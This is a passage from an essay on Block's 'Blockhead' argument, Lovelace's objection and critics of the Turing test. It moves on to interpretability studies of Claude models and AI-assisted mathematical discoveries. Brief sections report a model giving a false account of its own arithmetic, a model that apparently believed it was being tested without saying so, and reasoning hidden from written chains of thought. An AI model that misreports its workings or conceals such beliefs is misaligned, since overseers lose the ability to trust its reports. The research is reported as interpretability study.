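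Suppose that engineers find general principles of learning and problem-solving and build a machine that uses them, and that during a conversation it makes a pun none of them had imagined. The engineers deserve credit for building a machine that is good at puns, but Block held that the intelligence it shows is its own, just as a child's intelligence is its own and not its parents'. Turing had made a similar point with his teacher and pupil.

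Many machines fall between these two cases. The Engine would not have repeated anyone's answer when it calculated B₇, but it would have had no general ability to solve problems either. Block's contrast doesn't settle whether the Engine would have shown any intelligence of its own.

### The chess player and the radio

Another of Block's examples is a man, also called Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. He moves second against one and first against the other. When the first grandmaster makes a move, Jones makes the same move on the second board, waits for the reply and copies it onto the first board. The grandmasters are really playing each other, so Jones will win one game and lose the other, or draw both. The philosopher Georges Rey told Block that somebody had done this.

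Block used this story to answer a critic who accused him of inventing a new meaning for "intelligent" by adding a condition about what goes on inside. People already change their minds about Jones when they learn of his method. They usually judge intelligence by performance, but they accept that performance can mislead when it echoes someone else's intelligence.

Computer programs can use the same trick. Shieber printed a six-line program that takes two Turing tests at once by sending each judge's messages to the other. Each judge has a sensible conversation with the program because the replies come from the other judge, who is a person.

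Neither the chess player nor the six-line program would refute the repaired definition. Block explains why by comparing his machine to a two-way radio. A radio also produces sensible replies, but only while somebody at the other end answers the questions, so it has no capacity to reply by itself. The string-searching machine does have that capacity, because its programmers never hear the interrogator and their part ended once they had stored the strings. The machine therefore meets a definition that the radio fails, though both only pass on other people's intelligence.

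### The machine nobody made

In a footnote, Block imagined the same machine arising by cosmic accident. No Jones would have written its puns, but Block thought it would be just as unintelligent, because its information processing would still be "of the most elementary sort". So for Block, the machine's fault is not that its wit is borrowed, though these examples could easily give that impression.

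The footnote separates two explanations that the slogan about programmers conflates. The machine *seems* intelligent because of its programmers' work, and its simple processing explains why it *isn't*. In the accidental machine, luck rather than programming explains the appearance, but the processing is the same.

Block's main text is a little misleading about this. He wrote there that the definition fails because it can't distinguish a machine's own intelligence from its programmers', and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on its causes. Those causes might include who composed a reply years ago, or only the processing that led from the question to the answer. The footnote shows that the processing is enough for his argument.

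Block had much less to say about what better processing would be. He suggested that it might involve applying abstract principles of learning and problem-solving, and said he wished he could say more. He pointed out that if someone's definition of life implied that paper clips were alive, anyone could reject it without having a better definition. This is a fair defence of a counterexample, but without a fuller account of better processing, the argument gives little help in judging a machine that does more than look things up and less than a person does.

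### Lovelace's objection after Block

Block's machine originates even less than the Analytical Engine would have. The Engine could have calculated π or read it from a card, but Block's machine only looks up stored strings. Lovelace's denial that the Engine could originate anything is plainly true of this machine, because somebody wrote even its best jokes in advance, each for a specific point in a conversation.

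Block's argument doesn't support a general objection to machines, however. The string-searching machine is unintelligent because it only looks things up, not because people programmed it. To show that another machine is unintelligent for the same reason, a critic has to show that its processing is just as poor, which doesn't follow from its having been designed by people or its following a program.

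The accidental machine also shows that a result can lack a human author without the machine having originated it. No one ordered the machine's replies or knew how to order them, so Lovelace's reason for denying that the Engine originates anything does not apply. But when the machine produced a pun, it only retrieved one already on its tape, which does not count as making one up. Whether a machine originates a result therefore also depends on how the machine arrived at it.

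Block conceded only that a machine could have intelligence of its own. He did not discuss whether such a machine would originate anything, and an intelligent person can spend a career applying methods others discovered. Anyone who wants to credit a learning machine with a new idea still has to find out how it got the idea, but doesn't first have to answer the complaint that somebody built the machine.

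### A machine too big to exist

Block answered the objection that nobody could build his machine by saying that it only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*. In his later chapter, he compared that claim with the definition of a bachelor. If intelligence were the ability to pass the test, then even a universe with different laws of physics would contain no unintelligent machines that pass, just as it would contain no married bachelors.

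In 1981 Block also tried to show that the machine might be physically possible. If matter somewhere in the universe were infinitely divisible, he suggested, the tapes might fit into a space the size of a human head, and creatures as small as electrons might do the recording. Shieber objects that physics limits how much information a region can hold even if matter is infinitely divisible. In a later chapter, Block says simply that the machine is too big to exist. His argument against the definition doesn't need the tiny creatures.

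Block also suggested combining a fairly small tree with tricks like ELIZA's. Since real people get bored, misread questions and ramble, a machine wouldn't have to be perfect to do as well as they do. McDermott replies that nobody has shown how such tricks could substantially reduce a number like 10^17,500. A program that managed with a small tree would need to keep track of topics, grammar and facts, and it would then be much less obvious that it lacked intelligence.

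The machine's impossibility does matter if the Turing test is only a practical guide. Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, whom McDermott quotes, argue that Turing claimed only that a machine that does well *in the actual world* thinks. McDermott says he can't see what difference the other possible worlds make, but a bank that accepts a signature as proof of identity needs to worry only about forgers that the laws of nature allow.

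### Tests without a time limit

Block's programmers need to know how long the test will last, so a critic might propose a test with no time limit. Block replied that people have limits too, since few could pass a test lasting ninety years and none could pass one lasting five hundred.

A better version of the objection ignores death, boredom and limits on memory. A child who has learned long multiplication can multiply longer numbers if she gets more paper, but more paper won't help a child who has only memorised the tables up to twelve. Similarly, people might be able to converse for ever if they had unlimited memory and never lost interest, while the machine would still run out of strings.

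Block "cheerfully" accepted this difference. But a critic can describe it only by distinguishing the mechanisms that handle language from those that handle memory and motivation, which a behaviourist is not entitled to do. The objection therefore identifies something real that people have and the machine lacks, but the difference is in their internal workings, where Block said it would be.

The critic could try to avoid talking about mechanisms by supposing only that people never die of natural causes. Block answered that people might still fill up their memories if they had no way of erasing anything. Beings who became senile after two hundred years for this reason could have been perfectly intelligent until then, so the ability to go on forever can't be necessary for intelligence.

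Block also tried to show that being able to continue indefinitely isn't sufficient for intelligence. If people could remember only two hundred years of conversation, a machine whose strings formed loops a thousand years long might never seem to repeat itself. Or programmers who never heard the questions could keep adding to the tapes. These machines are harder to picture than the original machine, but a supporter of the definition has to explain why they would be intelligent, and their ability to continue indefinitely is a poor explanation.

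### Dennett's amendment

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a different repair at a conference in Cincinnati in 1978. He drew on a remark by the computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who said that the task of intelligence is to avert the constant threat of an exponential explosion of search. Such an explosion occurs when each additional step multiplies the work, as each exchange in the small tree multiplies the number of new replies by ten. Under Dennett's amended definition, intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly by a method that avoids such an explosion.

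The amended definition excludes the string-searching machine, but Block pointed out that adopting it also means conceding his main claim. Two machines could give exactly the same replies, yet only one would count as intelligent, because their methods differ. This dependence on method is a mild form of psychologism.

Block also found the amendment ambiguous. If a machine must avoid the explosion altogether, people may not qualify, because human thinking might only postpone it for long enough to be useful. If postponing it is enough, some version of his own machine might qualify. The second problem is less serious, since it depends on his doubtful suggestion that somebody could make the machine small enough to build.

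Finally, Block described machines that might satisfy the amendment without being intelligent. One calculates the paths of all the particles in your body to work out what you would type. It solves the same equations repeatedly, so simulating ten years need not take much more than ten times the work of simulating one. Another uses a description of your psychology. Block imagined replacing its computer with a tiny person who reads only Chinese. When someone asks for your favourite philosopher, this person deduces from a manual that you would make the noise "Heraclitus", without understanding either the question or the answer.

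These examples are much weaker than the string-searching machine. A detailed simulation of someone's psychology does a great deal of processing, and its states correspond to the person's own, so Block could not dismiss it as too simple. He said that his case about the simulators was incomplete. According to Shieber, Block told him in 2002 that what he had written about simulation went too far.

### Ben-Yami on reciting

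Ben-Yami's *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) agrees that the machine is unintelligent but places the fault in its linguistic behaviour, not in its internal processes. Ben-Yami compares the machine to a man who courts someone with poetry a friend is whispering to him. Anyone who knows about the friend can tell that the suitor is reciting, without knowing anything about his brain. Ben-Yami concludes that Block's example supports a version of behaviourism, and agrees with Wittgenstein that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside.

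The comparison shows that "behaviour" can mean more than the words someone produces. Reciting a poem and composing one are different acts, even if the words are the same, and people can often tell which is happening from the wider situation. If behaviourists may count that situation as part of the behaviour, they can say that the machine doesn't really converse.

But no one composed the accidental machine's replies, even though they are the same, so it is not reciting in the sense that the suitor recites his friend's words. To say what is wrong with its behaviour, a behaviourist would have to mention that it finds each reply ready-made on a tape, which is a fact about its internal processes. Block's explanation therefore covers both machines, while Ben-Yami's works only for the one with programmers.

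### Shieber's one-minute test

Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, accepts that Block's machine is conceivable and that passing a Turing test therefore doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. He argues that the test can still show, with a tiny chance of error, that a machine is not relying on memorised conversations.

Shieber borrows from computer science the idea of an interactive proof, in which one party convinces another of something by answering unpredictable questions. Suppose Peter claims that two enormous networks of points and lines have different shapes, and Victoria can't check this herself. She secretly picks one of the networks, scrambles its labels and asks Peter which one it was. He can work out the answer if the shapes differ, but if they are the same he can only guess, and will be right half the time. The chance that he guesses correctly twenty times in a row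 is about one in a million.

Shieber treats a series of Turing tests in the same way. A machine counts as having a general capacity for conversation if it would respond sensibly to at least half of all possible sequences of remarks. If a judge tries k sequences chosen at random, the probability that a machine without this capacity would respond sensibly to at least three quarters of them is less than e^(−k/16). This bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 sequences, and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000.

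A machine that relied on memory would need to store replies for a large share of the possible sequences, and their number grows exponentially with the length of the test. Shieber generously allows the universe a storage capacity of 10^200 bits, or roughly 2^670. English carries about one bit of information per character, so there are about as many different passages of 670 characters, or 140 words, as there are bits of storage. People speak that many words in less than a minute. Even if the universe could hold 10^1200 bits, the number of possible passages would match that capacity at 800 words, or about four minutes of talk.

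This is a good answer to the worry that a real machine might pass by looking up whole conversations, but it depends on the questions being varied enough. If a judge picked strings of characters at random, nearly all of them would be gibberish, and "I beg your pardon?" would be a sensible reply to most. If the judge stuck to small talk, as many interrogators do, the machine could manage with far fewer replies. Shieber makes a related point about rigged demonstrations. A reader of the transcript can't tell whether the judge kept to topics the machine could handle, so the test convinces only the person who chose the questions.

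Shieber's calculation also excludes only one kind of unintelligent machine. A program that passes without memorising conversations may still not be thinking, and finding out what language models do instead requires examining how they work internally. Shieber acknowledges that other arguments against the test might succeed. To conclude that a machine is intelligent, he needs the further premise that anything able to converse without exponential storage is intelligent. This premise is close to Dennett's amendment, and Block's simulators are meant as counterexamples to it.

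### McDermott's table without writers

McDermott goes further than the other critics and argues that the table itself might be intelligent. He agrees with Block that a table composed by human writers would not be, because it would only transmit the writers' thoughts. He also agrees that programs in general don't merely reflect the minds of their programmers. But he thinks a table could come about in another way.

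Suppose scientists write an intelligent program that accurately models Aunt Bertha's mind. An optimising compiler, software that rewrites programs to run faster, could work out in advance how the model would react to each possible opening remark. It would replace the instructions for reacting with the finished reply, then do the same for every possible second remark, and so on to the end of the hour. Eventually, only Block's table would be left, a gigantic list of instructions of the form "if the interrogator has typed this, print that". McDermott says that the program's abilities never change and that each transformation is mindless, and he sees no plausible point at which it could have stopped being intelligent.

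The same steps can turn a program that does arithmetic into one that doesn't. Suppose a program multiplies two one-digit numbers by repeated addition. A compiler could run it on all 100 pairs, store the products and delete the instructions for adding. The new program would give the same answers without adding anything. If the compiler replaced the calculations one at a time, the program would no longer be doing arithmetic by the end, though there might be no obvious moment at which it stopped.

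McDermott's transformations are also less mindless than he suggests. To find the model's reply to a remark, the compiler has to carry out the steps the model would use to produce it. If carrying out those steps amounts to thinking, the compiler produces a vast amount of Aunt Bertha's thinking while it fills in the table. The finished table would then be a record of thoughts that had already taken place, much like the table composed by writers, which McDermott rejects.

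McDermott's other argument is more successful, but it is compatible with Block's view. A diagram of the tree shows which reply follows each series of remarks, but not how a machine produces that reply. A working model of Aunt Bertha that ran for only an hour would fit the same diagram as a machine that looked everything up, so McDermott is right that nobody could tell from the diagram whether the machine was trivial. But Block had specified the machine that looked everything up, and he called it unintelligent because of how it found its replies.

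## What looking inside a language model adds

Block could call his string-searching machine unintelligent because he had decided how it worked. Nobody specified a language model's workings in that detail, so applying his argument to one requires finding out what goes on inside it. Block thought the same question about people was a matter for experiment. He imagined a critic asking how he knew that people don't look up their replies too, and answered by appealing to common sense and to the experiments in psychology journals. Researchers have started to collect comparable evidence about language models.

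### Training and tables

A language model is a calculation with billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in some text and gives a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Before training, the numbers are random. A training program runs the model on a passage of human writing, compares its probabilities with the word that actually follows, and changes the numbers slightly to make that word more likely. It repeats this with an enormous amount of text. The model can then write by choosing a likely word, adding it to the passage and repeating the calculation. Developers usually train it further to answer questions as an assistant. Anthropic explains in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that people don't program such models directly, and that during training the models learn their own strategies for solving problems.

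A language model is far too small to be a table of conversations like Block's. His tree needed about 10^750 replies for an hour of talk, whereas LLaMa-3.1-405B has about 4 × 10^11 numbers and uses them for every conversation. A more serious objection is that a model has stored a great deal of human writing and mostly pieces it back together. Models certainly do some of this. When a model recites a famous poem, Block's verdict on Jones's pun applies, and the credit belongs to the poet. The open question is how much of a model's output is recall of this kind and how much the model works out.

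Comparing a model's output with its training text gives only part of the answer. A long passage that matches word for word is almost certainly recall. But a sentence can be new even if producing it took little processing. A program with a list of capitals and one stock phrase could print hundreds of sentences that nobody has written before. A model might also work out a sum whose answer appears somewhere in its training text. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to study how the model produced the output as well as the output itself.

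### Adding without a table of sums

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The neurons in such a model are simple units that each produce a number, and most seem to respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore built a substitute that imitates the model using 30 million "features", many of which respond to a single recognisable concept. They traced which features affected which others on the way to an answer. Then they suppressed or boosted the same features in the original model and checked whether its answer changed as they expected.

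One of their examples is 36 + 59. A table of sums for all pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 would need 10,000 entries. Haiku avoids this by running two calculations in parallel. One estimates the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gives about 92. The other finds the last digit by looking up that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart, so this method gives the right answer whenever the estimate is off by less than 5.

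The last digit does come from memory, as for anyone who learned the addition table at school. But Haiku also uses this memorised fact in text that doesn't look like a sum. Lindsey and colleagues found the same feature active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. It was also active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, gives the year of publication. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which would not have happened if the model had simply remembered the year.

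The AI company Goodfire reports in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* that another model, Llama 3.1 8B, has a general-purpose addition module, which represents numbers as positions on circles. The paper's example is working out which month comes six months after August.

These findings would give Block good reason to say that a model doing addition is not a string-searching machine. They would not persuade him that it was intelligent, since a pocket calculator also does addition. But Haiku goes a little further than a calculator towards using abstract principles, which Block thought intelligence might require. A person has to choose which numbers to type into a calculator, but Haiku found the sum hidden in the journal reference without anyone pointing it out.

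### Old facts in new combinations

A model can also use both recall and computation to produce the same word. Lindsey and colleagues had Haiku complete a statement about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. The researchers found that features for Texas were active between the prompt and the answer. When they replaced these with features for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento". But they also found a more direct path from Dallas to Austin operating alongside the two steps.

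So Haiku reached "Austin" partly by reasoning and partly by something closer to association, and both facts it used presumably came from human writing. It would be hard to say what percentage of the answer it had recalled.

Another experiment is harder to explain by stored text. The researchers asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Haiku used many of the same features each time. Of the 27 features in the groups the researchers had labelled multilingual, 20 were active for all three questions. The researchers then replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms from an English prompt, and Haiku gave a word meaning "small" in the language of each question. In a string-searching machine, the three questions would begin three separate strings, and changing the English one would not affect the French. Haiku seems to have something like a general procedure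 for finding opposites, which is closer to the abstract principles Block had in mind.

### Planning a rhyme

The language model Haiku sometimes chooses a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it, even though it produces only one word at a time. Given a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", it wrote that his hunger "was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line.

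When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Haiku changed the words leading up to the rhyme to suit "habit". Interfering with these features at other points in the poem made no difference. The researchers also planted "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and Haiku ended the line with the planted word 70% of the time. Haiku had originally followed one poem's first line, about boxes of books, with "Stacked to the ceiling, a bibliophile's might". With "green" planted, it rewrote the whole line to reach that word: "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green".

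The researchers found planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed some, or the Haiku model may not always plan.

A string-searching machine could print the same couplet about the rabbit, but Jones would have chosen the rhyme and arranged the line to fit it long before anyone asked for a poem. Haiku makes these choices while it is writing. Of all these examples, planning a rhyme gives Block the best reason to credit a model with some intelligence of its own, because the model is choosing means to suit an end. He could still decline to call the couplet original, since people who plan every line of their verse may take all their ideas from others.

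None of these experiments shows what share of a model's output is recall. Lindsey and colleagues established that Haiku computes some of what it writes, but they got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes.

Block's argument doesn't depend on the exact proportion. People also recite things from memory, such as the national anthem, and they can still think. Block wrote that the whole point of his machine was "to substitute memory for intelligence". To dismiss a language model on the same grounds, a critic would have to show that it produces nearly all its output from memory, and the examples of addition, opposites and rhymes are evidence against that.

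### A false account of a correct sum

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it had got 95. It replied with the method taught in schools, saying that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But when they traced the calculation again, they found the same estimate and last-digit lookup as before. Their explanation is that the model learned to explain addition by imitating the explanations in its training text, and learned to do addition in a different way.

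Suleyman warned about this kind of talk. Haiku's description of its own workings was fluent and plausible but wrong, and nobody could have discovered the error from the conversation. Other things a model reports about itself may be more closely connected to what is happening inside it. To test that, an experimenter needs to know the model's internal state before asking about it.

### Planting a concept

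In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) put a chosen internal state into a model himself. To find the pattern for a word such as "bread", he asked the model to tell him about bread and recorded its internal activity just before it answered. He then subtracted the average activity for other words. In the main experiment, he told the model that researchers might inject a thought into it, asked whether it detected one, and added one of these patterns to its activity while it answered.

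Lindsey did this with 50 randomly chosen words. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two models that did best, noticed the planted concept and named it correctly in about 20% of trials when he planted it at the most effective strength and stage of the model's processing. In 100 trials with nothing planted, it never claimed to detect anything.

The low success rate matters less than whether the successes have a duller explanation. Lindsey checked several:

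- A planted pattern might simply make the model more likely to say yes. He planted the same patterns while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answered no, and it did not say yes any more often.
- The model might claim to detect a thought because that gave it an excuse to mention the planted word. He changed the question so that, if it detected nothing, it could talk about any concept it liked. It still detected the planted one in 18% of 50 trials.
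- The model might notice that it kept writing about bread and draw the obvious conclusion. But in the successful trials it reported an injected thought before it had written anything that gave the word away.

But the ability is fragile. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, its answers suggested that it had noticed the planted concept in only 2 of 50 trials. Meaningless random patterns worked less well than real concepts, and even at a much greater strength, the model noticed them in only 9 of 100 trials.

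In another experiment, Lindsey forced a model to answer "bread" where the word made no sense, then asked whether it had meant to say that. It normally called the answer an accident. But if he had first planted the pattern for "bread" in its internal activity, the model tended to accept the word as its own and invent a reason for having thought of it. It was apparently checking the word against its earlier internal activity. This is better than guessing, but someone who tampers with that activity can make the model claim an intention it never had.

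### Later experiments

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main experiment on large models whose inner workings are open to the public. These models could often detect that something had happened but could not reliably identify it. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". Opus 4.1 named the right concept often enough to suggest that it sometimes does better, but the rest of a model's report may be inaccurate even when the detection is correct.

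Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, also found moderate rates of detection and no false alarms. They concluded that the ability comes largely from the later training that turns a model into an assistant, not from the first stage of learning to predict text. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes how a fairly small model, DeepSeek-7B, learned to report planted concepts through direct training. It correctly named "volcano", a concept it had not practised on.

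Even if training produces these reports, Suleyman's charge of circular reasoning doesn't seem to fully account for them. Training can explain why a model is willing to talk about injected thoughts, but it can't by itself explain why the model named a volcano when researchers had planted the thought of one. A script learned in advance would have produced the same words whatever they planted.

### Self-knowledge without an answer about feeling

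Lindsey counts a model's statement about itself as introspection only if it is true and depends on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. This requirement is sensible, since a man who says "I'm hungry" every hour will sometimes be right without knowing whether he is hungry. A model that describes itself as a language model may likewise be right only because its developers trained it to say so. The model's reports of planted concepts meet the requirement, at least in the successful trials.

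Lindsey adds that the report must not depend on the model reading its own output, and that the model must represent the state *as* a state of its own, not merely produce the word. He has good evidence for the first of these but only indirect evidence for the second, mostly from the fact that the model had to report whether it detected a thought before naming one.

If the model meets all the conditions, it has some self-knowledge, in the sense that it can detect facts about its own processing and report them. A functionalist can count this as one part of the organisation that a mind needs. Someone who doubts that the model has any experience can accept the result without giving up that doubt.

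Block's robot with people in its head shows why. An experimenter could secretly change the card on the bulletin board from G to M. The people would then follow the entries for M, and the robot, because it is organised like a person, might report that an odd thought had just occurred to it. The report would be true, and the change of card would have caused it. Yet Block doubted in 1978 that this robot had experiences, even though he assumed that its internal states affected what it said. If absent qualia are possible, a system without experience could pass every version of Lindsey's test.

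Some models in Lindsey's experiments also claimed to have emotional reactions to the planted concepts. He did not treat these claims as findings, because he had planted only concepts and had no independent record of any emotion to check the claims against.

### How much researchers can see

The experiments on Haiku depend on a substitute model that copies the original imperfectly. Lindsey and colleagues represent the differences as "error nodes" in their diagrams, and they can't interpret what these contain. They also don't explain what determines which earlier words the model draws on. That matters for the opposites example, where one of the most important steps seems to work by changing which words are used. Suppressing and boosting features in the original model is a valuable check, but it confirms only the parts of the process the researchers have already noticed.

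The labels are uncertain as well. According to *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, different teams mapped the same model and got different results. A feature that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no apparent connection to God. A feature that researchers call "rabbit" may be broader or narrower in meaning than the English word.

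Fully explaining how a model works has proved hard, and two leading teams no longer make it their main aim. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but now gives more attention to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

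One practical reason Lindsey gives for the change is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so people who read only a model's written reasoning may miss more of what it does.

Some newer tools translate a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a pattern of activity in words, and another to rebuild the pattern from the description. If the second copy succeeds, the description must have contained information about the pattern. They used this method to find cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 apparently believed that it was being tested but did not say so. Because the training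 rewards accurate rebuilding rather than truth, the researchers checked their findings by other methods, and anyone who uses such a description as evidence of what a model thinks should do the same.

Cammarata is more optimistic about a complete account. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay Goodfire published in October 2026, he argues that researchers gave up too early on studying neurons directly and didn't need to substitute features for them. He estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of "neuron poles", the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activity, have one main job, and only 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what one counts as a single job.

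Others disagree sharply. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, quotes Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center as estimating that less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings is understood. The two estimates are less contradictory than they look, because knowing what each neuron responds to is different from knowing how billions of connections combine to produce a reply.

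## What machine discoveries show about originating

Lovelace's objection is about where a machine's results come from, so those results are the most direct evidence on it. Researchers have also tried twice to turn the objection into a test for machines.

### The Lovelace tests

Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing test, and the (better) Lovelace test*, complained that the imitation game rewards trickery, because the people who build programs for it know they have only tried to fool the judges. They proposed a test that depends on what a machine's designer can explain. *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025) lists its conditions. A machine passes if:

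1. it produces an output;
2. the output comes from processes the machine could repeat;
3. the designer cannot explain how the machine produced it.

The second condition excludes lucky accidents, such as a loose wire that improves a tune. The third makes sense for a program whose author wrote its rules by hand. If she can trace a story back to plots and rules she put in, the story is largely hers.

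However, nobody writes a language model's rules by hand, and its developers can't explain most of what it does. Until Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, nobody could have explained how it got 95, although it could repeat the process at any time. The answer met all three conditions until the researchers explained it, and then it failed the third. Haiku had not changed, and it had not originated 95 even before the explanation, so a designer's failure to explain an output may show only the designer's ignorance.

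Explaining how a machine produced an output doesn't show that the machine lacked originality. If a psychologist traced every step by which a composer arrived at a melody, the melody would still be the composer's.

The computer scientist Mark Riedl revised the test in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (2014). According to R&D World, he thought the original had no clear or measurable parameters. In his version, a human judge names a type of work and sets conditions for it in ordinary language. The judge might ask for a story about a lighthouse keeper, then for one that also includes a wedding and a stolen goose, then for one that tells all of this in reverse order. A machine's score is the average number of challenges it passes per judge, according to the survey *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021).

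Riedl's test measures how well a machine can meet demands. The more conditions a story must meet, the less likely it is that a suitable one already exists for the machine to copy, so a high score is reasonable evidence that the machine didn't just recall a story. But judges don't have to decide whether the story is surprising, so a competent writer of conventional stories would do well. To find out whether a machine has originated something, it is more useful to ask who contributed what to a particular result.

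### A new algorithm for 3-SAT

In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of its models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed it around 25 years earlier, and hundreds of studies relied on it, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026).

The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT. A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", each mentioning at most three variables. The task is to determine whether any choice of true or false for each variable satisfies every condition. With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices, so a computer that tries them all doubles its work with every extra variable. Cleverer methods double their work only with every few extra variables. The hypothesis was that any method's work must at least double each time some fixed number of variables is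 added.

The new algorithms have no such limit. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the algorithms' running time as 2 to the power of roughly n × (log log n)/√(log n). If we ignore constant factors and use base-2 logarithms, the fraction multiplying n is about 0.66 when n is 2^100, 0.13 when n is 2^10,000 and 0.02 when n is 2^1,000,000. It keeps shrinking towards zero as n grows, which contradicts the hypothesis.

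The fraction shrinks so slowly that the algorithms have no practical use. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimates that Anthropic's version overtakes the best older methods only when the number of variables reaches 2 to the power of 2.2 trillion. His improvements reduce the exponent to 8.6 billion, which still requires far more variables than there are atoms in the universe (about 2²⁶⁶).

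Majdoddin also explains how the algorithm works. It first turns the problem into a sum over a network of points, with a line joining every pair. Each line carries a string of bits, and each point has a table that gives a number for every combination of strings on its lines. A computer could find the sum by trying every way of filling in the strings, multiplying the matching numbers from the tables each time and adding up the products. But the number of cases grows quickly, from 8 for three points with one bit per line to 2⁶⁰ for four points with ten bits per line.

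To avoid going through every case, one can give each point its own copy of the strings on its lines and add a test that the two copies on a line match. The test equals 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. For single bits a and b, it can take this form:

½ + ½ × (−1)ᵃ × (−1)ᵇ

The first term involves neither bit. The second is the product of a part that depends only on a and a part that depends only on b, so a computer can deal with the two ends of the line separately. Applying this identity one bit at a time saves no work, because every bit doubles the number of terms. Anthropic's algorithm rewrites the tests on whole sets of lines together, as an exact sum of positive and negative terms that each take little computation in their own order. It then merges groups of points and repeats the procedure on the merged network. Each level of repetition reduces the computation per bit by a constant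 factor.

Majdoddin asked whether this was an older technique in another form. For three points it is, since the method gains nothing over established ones. For four points, if each line can carry N different strings, every method in two established families needs at least about N⁴ steps, while the new method needs about N³·⁹³. The difference is small, but it shows that the model did more than apply a known procedure to a new problem.

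Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input, though people had supplied the question and some of the tools. For example, to cover every 3-SAT problem, the algorithm uses sparsification, a way of splitting a formula with many clauses into many formulas with fewer clauses each, which Impagliazzo and Paturi had helped to develop.

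### The Riemann hypothesis

People contributed more to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Under the hypothesis, all the points where a certain function equals zero lie on a single line, apart from the negative even numbers. This limits the error in the usual estimates of the number of primes. For instance, there are 78,498 primes below a million, and the standard estimate is about 78,628.

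Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November 2026, having found it with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day.

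Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) says the joint work took about six weeks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's account in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. By that account, he and Claude combined two quite different ideas in a simplified setting, and he then guided them to the corresponding situation in the real problem. After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

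Alpöge gave one example for other mathematicians. Stepanov had proved an analogous statement about systems called function fields, using an argument that relies on solutions counting more than once, as x = 2 counts twice in (x − 2)² = 0. The whole numbers have no equally convenient counterpart. Alpöge and Claude were considering whether a chain of operations called theta lifts could serve the same purpose, and Claude suggested that for a sum of length X, the chain should have √X links.

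So Alpöge supplied the direction and Claude supplied at least one of the decisive steps. Alpöge said he was presenting the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. The work also drew on another machine's result. His timeline begins with an OpenAI announcement on 6 October, and Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* explains that one of OpenAI's models had by then proved a weaker form of the hypothesis.

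Nobody can tell from this record whether Claude would have found the proof without Alpöge. To find out, someone would have to give the same model the same problem and not intervene.

### Four thousand problems

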